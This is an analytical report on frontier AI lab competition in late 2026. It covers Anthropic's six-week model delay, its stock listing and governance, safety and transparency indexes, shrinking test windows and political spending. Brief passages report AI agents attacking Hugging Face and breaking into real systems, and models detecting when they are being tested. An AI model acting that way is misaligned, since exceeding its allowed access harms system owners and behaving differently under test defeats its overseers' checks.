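Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that rivals will slow down if a lab credibly commits to more safety and less speed. Anthropic's commitment is hard to rely on because it is voluntary and may end in January, and because the company withdrew a stronger promise in February.

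OpenAI voiced agreement with Anthropic, arguing for limits on the whole industry the same day Amodei's essay was published. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower score generally means a more capable model. Labs would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI better.

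In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover argued that such a limit would help but would be easy to game. For example, a lab could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would treat every text containing a Z as impossible. Labs could also keep improving their methods during the limit and catch up quickly once it ended. They noted that Pachocki hadn't said who would enforce the limit. Until other labs sign up, the proposal doesn't require OpenAI to do anything.

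OpenAI had paused training in August and September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so before Anthropic's delay and after failures of its own. Those pauses are a better test of the prediction, with the roles reversed. Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's August pause until its own model misbehaved. In late September, while OpenAI was holding back, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and took customers from OpenAI. Anthropic talks the most about setting an example, but it didn't slow down when OpenAI set one. One case can't refute a model, though, and OpenAI's pauses were temporary too.

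Embedded evaluators spread much faster. In mid-November, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Between the two announcements, the White House Accord called for outside auditors, so imitation isn't the only possible explanation. An evaluator also costs a lab far less than a slower schedule.

As of early December, the announcement was less than a week old, so rivals could still respond. A matching delay by OpenAI, Google or xAI would be much stronger evidence than another proposal.

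### Whether Anthropic should stop alone

Anthropic has always justified building a technology it considers dangerous by arguing that the alternative is worse. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls this a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier and not "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". Amodei now adds that a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

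A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. If Anthropic gets to very powerful AI first, things have an 80% chance of going well, but if another company does, the chance is only 60%. Anthropic stopping alone would then look like a bad bet, because it would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

But staying in the race doesn't guarantee winning it. If Anthropic has an even chance of coming first, staying gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, only 10 points higher than leaving. Stopping might also persuade governments or other labs to act. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. If Anthropic were sure to win by staying, stopping would be better only if it had more than a 57% chance of causing that slowdown. This threshold falls to 29% if Anthropic's chance of winning is a half, and to 19% if it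 is a third. People can reasonably disagree about whether even 19% is realistic, but the case for staying is much weaker than it looks from the gap between 80% and 60%.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that Anthropic doesn't make the race more dangerous. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that it does, because a lab that stays in front to set an example leads others to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Mowshowitz considers those practices far from adequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't make up for the added speed. METR's findings lend this some support, since Anthropic, which asks everyone to slow down, has roughly doubled its own pace.

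Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the bet altogether. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days each time gives humanity 84 more days. Like others in his camp, he wants labs to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position that Scott Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended. Häggström's conclusion follows easily if disaster is likely whoever builds the AI, but much less easily for someone who thinks a careful developer could greatly lower the risk.

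China is the hardest part of the dispute. Lifland agrees with Amodei that the American lead is too short for the United States to slow down alone for many years, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He wants American labs to pause research now, partly to convince China that they are serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He and his colleagues also argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese labs learn from the answers of American models and might steal American labs' methods or weights. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. The better China's own research is, the sooner the United States would lose its lead by pausing.

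## Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei could make that decision knowing that public shareholders could not vote him out, because Anthropic had designed its shares to prevent that. The same design may not oblige anyone to put the public first.

### The sale

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The next day, the company set the price at $83. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion, and the banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion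 from these sales after fees, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Other figures are lower because people count the shares differently. At that price, the share counts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) give a value of about $1.1 trillion for existing shares, or $1.3 to $1.4 trillion including stock options and shares promised to staff.

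Anthropic needs the money mainly for compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2 the company had commitments of about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $71 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September.

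Anthropic's third-quarter results show why a lab signs such long contracts. The company had reported an adjusted profit, but under standard accounting it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. A lab can get cheaper compute by committing to years of payments, but it then has to keep growing to afford them.

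The new money, added to the $131 billion Anthropic had in October, gives it nearly $250 billion, enough to cover payments of $71 billion a year for three and a half years without any sales. For now it can afford to release a model six weeks late, but a slowdown lasting several years would make its contracts much harder to meet.

### Who elects the directors

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic didn't think this was enough, as it explains in *The Long Term Benefit Trust*. The legal form allows directors to consider outsiders when deciding, for example, whether to release a model, but it doesn't make directors accountable to them.

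Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as its outside lawyers, call it an attempt to fine-tune corporate governance. The trust's single Class T share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

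Shareholders elect the other three directors, but the founders control that vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders can therefore keep control after giving away nearly all their stock, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

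| | Votes | Stake in profits | Power in a dispute over a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None | Can replace most of the board but can't order a delay |
| Founders (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three | None from this share | Can defeat any general shareholder vote |
| Employees (Class E) | A few specified matters | None from this share | Can overrule the trust together with the founders |
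| Public and other ordinary holders (Class A) | 49.9% of general votes | Yes | Can sell or sue |
| Business partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires | Yes | Can sell, sue or use their contracts |

The business partners include Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock, and Google, with 13.4%. Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they profit as both shareholders and suppliers if it keeps expanding. They have no vote, but their contracts let them set conditions on financing and unpaid rent. Zinner notes that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

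### A dispute over a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn billions of dollars, and someone wants to hold it back for six months.

If the founders want the delay, they will get it even if every other shareholder opposes it. The other shareholders could not elect even one director, and if they won all three general seats, the trust's four directors would still outvote them. But these shareholders could sell their shares, and a lower price would hurt Anthropic's staff. Options and promised shares, which mostly go to employees, cover about 2.8 billion shares, worth about $235 billion at the offer price before subtracting what staff must pay for the options. If the price fell by 20%, these holdings would lose at least $47 billion in value. Investors can therefore put pressure on management through its employees.

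The trust would have a harder time if it wanted the delay and the founders didn't. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would first have to learn that the model was dangerous, then persuade or replace the four directors they elect. That majority could then dismiss Amodei or instruct him to wait. If this took a month, the model might already be on sale.

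Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Employees may well care more about safety than other shareholders, but they would be voting on a delay that could make them poorer. If the board dismissed Amodei and staff and investors sided with him, it might be unable to make the dismissal last, as OpenAI's board was with Altman.

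The directors elected by the trust might instead want to release a model that the founders think is dangerous. They could outvote the founders' three directors, and the Class F share gives the founders no power to remove them. Only the trustees could remove them, so the outcome would depend on how cautious the trustees are. The four current trustees are the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None made a career in AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the expertise trustees should have. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

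A split among the founders would give public investors real influence. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares. Shareholders who want faster growth could then win general votes while the company's leaders disagree about whether to slow down.

### Who can sue over the public purpose

Under Delaware corporate law, only shareholders can sue to make directors of a public benefit corporation balance the three interests. Someone harmed by an AI model can bring an ordinary claim for compensation, but can't sue Anthropic for neglecting its purpose. Anthropic is not a charity either, so no attorney general represents its beneficiaries as Delaware's does for OpenAI's nonprofit.

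The listing has made it much easier for shareholders to bring this kind of suit. In a private company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion. A campaign group with a generous donor could now qualify with $2 million of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price. Many employees would qualify too. The trust probably wouldn't, because its only share has no claim on profits.

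Winning a lawsuit would be much harder. The law treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed, the director had no personal interest in it, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A board that read the test results, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably meet this standard. Even if it failed to, plaintiffs would struggle to get damages, because the law doesn't count such a failure as bad faith unless the company's charter says so.

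This lenient standard also protects directors who choose caution. An investor who lost money because of a delay could bring the same kind of suit, arguing that the directors had neglected shareholders' financial interests, but would probably lose for the same reasons. The public benefit duty mostly gives directors freedom, whether or not they want to be careful.

Investors have stronger rights over what a company tells them. Under federal securities law, a buyer with one share can sue over a misleading prospectus. If Anthropic misdescribed its safety practices and its shares fell when the truth came out, investors could claim compensation for their losses. That gives the company a reason to describe its safety work accurately, though the money would go to shareholders, not to people harmed by an unsafe model.

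### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Lichtenberg quotes. It also tells buyers that Anthropic may give up profit for its purpose and that they will have almost no influence over that decision. Holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Because the founders control most of the votes, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its rules on independent directors.

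Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, so investors learned that the company's plan depends on something its chief executive considers dangerous. They also learned that about 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud platforms of three competitors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

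The listing also led Anthropic to disclose some safety information earlier. On November 2, it added a warning to the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, eight days before it announced that it had done so. Anthropic may already have known what METR was about to publish, so the listing may not have been the only reason for the warning. But a company about to sell $81 billion of shares has a strong reason to disclose such information before someone else does.

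Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger. He writes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary problems, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

Part of the problem is that a prospectus is meant to tell buyers what could reduce the value of their shares. In the earlier example, a safety test prevents 100 units of harm, only 5 of which would fall on the lab. A prospectus has to describe only those 5, and Anthropic could leave out the other 95 without misleading any investor. People who want to know how much danger a lab creates for everyone else need a different document, such as its risk reports, but investors can't claim compensation just because those reports leave out harm to others.

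Mowshowitz also concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The November delay, which lasted six weeks, shows that his conclusion was too strong for at least that period.

Other critics objected to the company itself. Nolan reports that days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

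### How investors reacted to the delay

If shareholders punished restraint, one would expect the price to fall when Anthropic announced the delay on November 30, twelve days after it priced the shares. The price rose sharply instead:

| Date | Anthropic shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 | Offer price of $83 | |
| November 19 | Closed just above $97 | US indexes at seven-month lows |
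| November 20 | Closed at $88.91 | |
| November 24 | Fell below $83 for the first time | |
| November 27 | Rose 11.0% | Nasdaq Composite up 2.3% |
| November 30 (delay announced) | Rose 15.9% to $106.45 | Nasdaq Composite up 1.5% |

The first-day figures come from Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and the November 24 figures come from Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. The daily gains at the end of the month come from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

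The rise on November 30 added about $200 billion to Anthropic's value, but the delay probably wasn't the main cause. The shares had gained 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement. On November 30 they opened about 7% higher, when investors could already have read Amodei's essay, and more than half of the day's gain came after that.

Rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some kinds of encryption gave investors another reason to buy. According to AiSeek, which cites the New York Post, investors expected an announcement. A lab whose model could do this might look more valuable, whatever its training schedule. Shareholders may also have liked the essay's proposed compulsory waiting period, because it would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

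The effect of a short delay would be hard to see in Anthropic's share price, which often moved by 8% or more in a day. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so even if the delay cost it all its revenue for six weeks, the loss would be $7.8 billion, or 0.6% of what the company was worth before the announcement. The actual loss should be far smaller. The first days of trading are also a poor guide because the public offering covered only about 8% of the company. Many insiders can't sell until their lock-up agreements expire, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, warns that their sales could push the price down.

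Analysts mostly discussed other things. On November 24, before the delay, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush were still positive about the shares, which had fallen below the offer price. On the day of the announcement, Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives & Co. predicted a price of $120 by the end of the year and pointed to Anthropic's revenue growth.

The reaction counts against the idea that investors will dump a lab's shares at any sign of caution, but it is little evidence of how they would respond to a year's delay, or to one that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers. It also didn't test the control structure, since Amodei chose the delay himself and the trust didn't have to impose it.

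### Protecting the mission or the founders

Anthropic's defenders can argue that the structure suits a company with a public purpose. Without the Class F share, public investors would elect three directors and might one day vote to sell the company or change its charter. The share also prevents a fund that buys a large stake from forcing Anthropic to release a model early. The founders get no extra profit from this control, and their pledges to give away most of their wealth leave them with less to lose from a delay. Anthropic has also put 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund.

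But founders with no public mission use similar shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in much the same way, and Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with such shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have little reason to refuse them. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and they gained them just as outsiders were about to get votes.

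Both descriptions fit the Class F share, because protection from shareholders helps the founders whether they want to be careful or simply to stay in charge. The power to overrule the trust is better evidence of their motives. The trustees have no financial stake and can't profit from speeding up a release, so the mission doesn't need protection from their greed. The founders could reply that trustees who choose their own successors might become careless or incompetent, and that someone has to be able to correct them. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic gave this power to the people the trust is supposed to check.

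The balance shifts toward the trust over time. The founders' share ends once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, which could take decades, while the trust's share has no end date. If Amodei is right that the worst dangers could arrive within a year, the founders will still be in control when the most important decisions come up.

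## Safety spending, testing and lobbying compared across companies

The public usually hears about a lab's decision because it was dramatic or expensive, or ended up in court. These decisions may not be typical of the company that made them, let alone of the industry. Several groups have therefore tried to measure the same practices at every large AI company.

### Grades for safety

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered public documents, news reports and survey answers about nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score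 is the average of its grades in the six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
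| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The last column covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All three leading companies scored lowest there and highest on information sharing.

Grades have changed little at the top. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI's recent fall means almost nothing, since its score is 0.02 below a C+. xAI's fall is more meaningful. For the first time, the company didn't answer the survey, and reviewers criticized it because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. But the institute had also added two indicators since the winter, on safety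 incidents and military use, and both were more likely to lower grades than to raise them.

The reviewers objected most strongly that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the labs' voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

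The index partly measures agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organized in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still be careful. But the survey and the statement are only two of the ten indicators for information sharing, so they can't explain why Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI.

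### Scores for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and electricity, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and with what effects. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

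The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes in method. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. They also added four companies with low scores, which account for about half of the drop, since the average without them would have been 49. The large differences between companies are harder to explain this way, because all were scored on the same new indicators. OpenAI fell by 14 points and Meta by 29, while Anthropic and Google fell by 5 and 6.

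Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

Commercial incentives could explain what the companies chose to disclose. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before releasing a model and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could be used in a lawsuit. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about their environmental impact.

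Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, were far more open, possibly because business customers ask more questions. IBM also had less to hide, because the model it was scored on cost about $10 million to build and a rival at the frontier would learn little from its methods.

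### Disclosure and safety

A transparency ranking doesn't measure safety, as IBM's score shows. A company can fully describe a dangerous model or keep good precautions secret. The Safety Index tries to grade practice but has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true and that it often can't distinguish a company with poor precautions from one that doesn't disclose them. It left out model-weight security because companies rarely disclose enough about it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

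The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic, which ranked first overall, also broke into real systems. A high grade therefore didn't mean that a lab had its own tests under control. The grades aren't worthless, though, since the leading labs run more powerful agents than most of the others and disclosed these incidents themselves.

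Disclosure still matters because outsiders can't check a precaution they don't know about. It is better to treat disclosure as necessary for judging safety than as evidence of safety.

### Staff and research

No frontier lab publishes how much it spends on safety, which would be the simplest measure of its effort. The published figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts include marketing but not safety. When the institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but didn't give their sizes.

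In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the long-term safety of AGI had left. In late 2026 Anthropic moved more than 100 people to alignment, security and monitoring. Neither figure is a share of total staff, and "safety" can include anything from filtering spam to studying deception.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, it classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. That is 15 to 18% of the companies' papers and 12 to 13% of the universities', depending on whether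 the published totals already include the safety papers. By this measure, the companies don't neglect safety research compared with the universities.

Company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once people use a model, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Companies seldom publish work like OpenAI's study with MIT of how ChatGPT's heavy users fare. Research on bias has become almost entirely the work of academics.

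Strauss and colleagues blame incentives for the shortage of research by AI labs on how their products harm customers. A lab that documents these harms gives evidence to plaintiffs and regulators, while a paper on alignment usually improves the lab's reputation and sometimes its product. Outsiders can't easily study these harms themselves because the companies hold the records of how people use their models.

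But universities did hardly any better, at 6%. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found the same pattern in the wider field after examining 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, not only those from companies. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and alignment training made up 72% of them. About 1% studied people, and 0.8% used data from systems in real use. Academics have no product to protect, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Lack of access to data is another reason, and convenience is probably one too, because a researcher can run a benchmark in an afternoon, while a study of people needs participants, ethical approval and months of waiting. Some of the gap also comes from how papers are labelled, since the same study found 4,226 papers on AI ethics, where research on people and institutions is much more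 common.

Incentives better explain some smaller gaps in research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about the risks that arise when AI systems interact (multi-agent safety), and the review predicted little growth in companies' incentives to study them. A lab that worked out how to prevent accidents between its agents and a competitor's would fund the research alone, but the competitor would benefit too. By 2026 agents were working in large teams, so the early lack of research mattered more.

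All these studies count papers, which is a poor measure of effort. A lab may do excellent work without publishing it, and one large experiment may take more effort than 50 small ones.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said they discovered some dangerous abilities only two months in. For the reasoning model o3, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made testing more efficient.

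Both accounts could be true. A computer can put 10,000 known questions to a model overnight, so such tests take much less time than in 2023. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to ask about, such as the GPT-4 tester's example.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. Outside experts complained that the report contained too little detail to judge the model's risks. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, which Google denied. Calling the release experimental may have been fair, but people were already using the model before the report came out. OpenAI gave a similar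 reason in April 2025 for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

Documentation improved in 2026, partly because California's SB 53 has required large developers since January to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI listed the outside groups that had tested GPT-5.5 and what each had looked for. Google named three outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also admitted that it had made very minor changes to the model after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model's summary report. Google gives fuller details only for models it considers new flagships, and it counted Gemini 3.0 Pro as the last of those. The dispute of 2025 therefore continues in a milder form, because the company still decides which models get a full report. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said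 they had released exactly the version they tested.

There is less evidence that outside testers have regained the time they used to have. Two companies reported that the longest any outside tester had before release was between two and three weeks. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked the capacity, although it was working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. OpenAI also said that many of its own staff were already using the model before outside tests ended, which matters more now that models can do damage from inside a company. The evaluators who have since moved into the labs have months, but they mostly assess the company's practices, which doesn't replace a check on each release.

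Testers also need more time than they used to. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a tester may need several days to establish that a good result reflects how the model behaves outside the test.

Some outside tests aren't very independent either. Google pays its testers, though it says the payment never depends on what they find. Meta listed Scale AI as an independent tester, though Meta had bought a large stake in the company in 2025. Z.ai commissioned no outside tests. A human uplift trial measures whether people with access to a model get further with a dangerous task than people without it. No company ran one on its flagship model in the index. The method is practical, since Anthropic had run such a trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

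### Money in the 2026 elections

Labs often say they would accept stricter rules if their rivals had to follow them too. Their political spending is one way to check. These are the sums that the main groups had raised or promised by February 2026, nine months before the congressional elections, so they are not final totals:

| Who paid | Sum | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others, through Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | One national framework in place of separate state laws |
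| Meta, through its own committees | $65 million for state elections | State politicians who favor AI development |
| Anthropic, through Public First Action | $20 million | Transparency rules for frontier labs, and no federal ban on state laws without strong federal protections |

Groups that wanted lighter rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic gave, although Public First Action hoped to raise at least $50 million in total. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, not OpenAI's. They also gave $25 million to a committee that supports President Trump.

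Ordinary lobbying involves smaller sums. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

Leading the Future picked Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law binds every large lab that operates in the state, so fear of losing ground to more reckless American rivals is a poor reason to oppose it.

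Leading the Future argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. That would be a good objection to 50 conflicting technical standards, but it is weaker against a requirement to publish a plan and report accidents, which takes little time away from building models. The group's main backers are investors, who profit from fast growth whether or not there is a race, so their spending is better evidence of what investors want than of what the labs' managers would accept.

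Anthropic's donation could reflect a desire for rules that apply to everyone, self-interest, or both. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulation that would favor it. Anthropic already publishes safety plans, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be good for the public. The donation would be more convincing evidence of concern for the public if the company also supported rules that would hurt it. The compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposed in November is closer to such a rule.

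In the institute's view, the public statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It advised Google DeepMind and OpenAI to make their policy positions match what they say about safety.

### What would count as neglect

Nobody knows what share of its budget a frontier lab should spend on safety. A lab that spent 30% on useless tests would be worse than one that spent 5% on good ones. Neglect therefore has to be judged by some other standard, and there are at least three.

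The easiest standard to apply to a lab is whether it kept its own promises. If people familiar with the team are right, OpenAI neglected the research for which it had promised a fifth of its 2023 computing power. Felstead notes that OpenAI's charter also worried about AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", which is close to what the Financial Times's sources described. But this standard favors labs that promise little. Mistral can't break a safety framework because it hasn't published one, and Anthropic gets the most criticism for retreating partly because it had promised the most.

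Other dangerous industries offer a standard that labs can't lower by promising less. Strauss and colleagues point out that drug, car and aircraft makers face independent tests and compulsory disclosure that have no equivalent in AI. American regulators aim to review a typical new drug within about ten months of accepting the application, whereas outside testers of a new model get two or three weeks. The drug timeline shouldn't be copied exactly, because a drug stays the same for decades but a model may be obsolete before a ten-month review ends, and people would lose the benefits in the meantime. The rules about who controls the review carry over better. A drug company can't choose its own examiner, set the length of the review or decide that its drug isn't new enough to need one, while labs could still do much of this in 2026.

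Nuclear power is closer to AI in one respect, because an accident at one plant hurts every operator. After Three Mile Island, the American industry set up a body to inspect its members' plants, and operators share the cost of insuring against a very large accident. Trout similarly wants a specialized insurer, ideally owned by the labs, to cover the AI catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would have a financial interest in its members taking care.

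The third standard is what the labs say they would do if every lab had to do the same. Hassabis has supported a joint pause, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed having the option to slow or pause development. A company that would slow down under a common rule is admitting that it now moves faster than it thinks wise. That is the most useful admission for judging how much harm competition does, because it comes from the people making the decisions. But they give up nothing by making it. The institute notes that every such offer depends on labs in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that can be checked. The offers don't define what would start a pause or who would end it.

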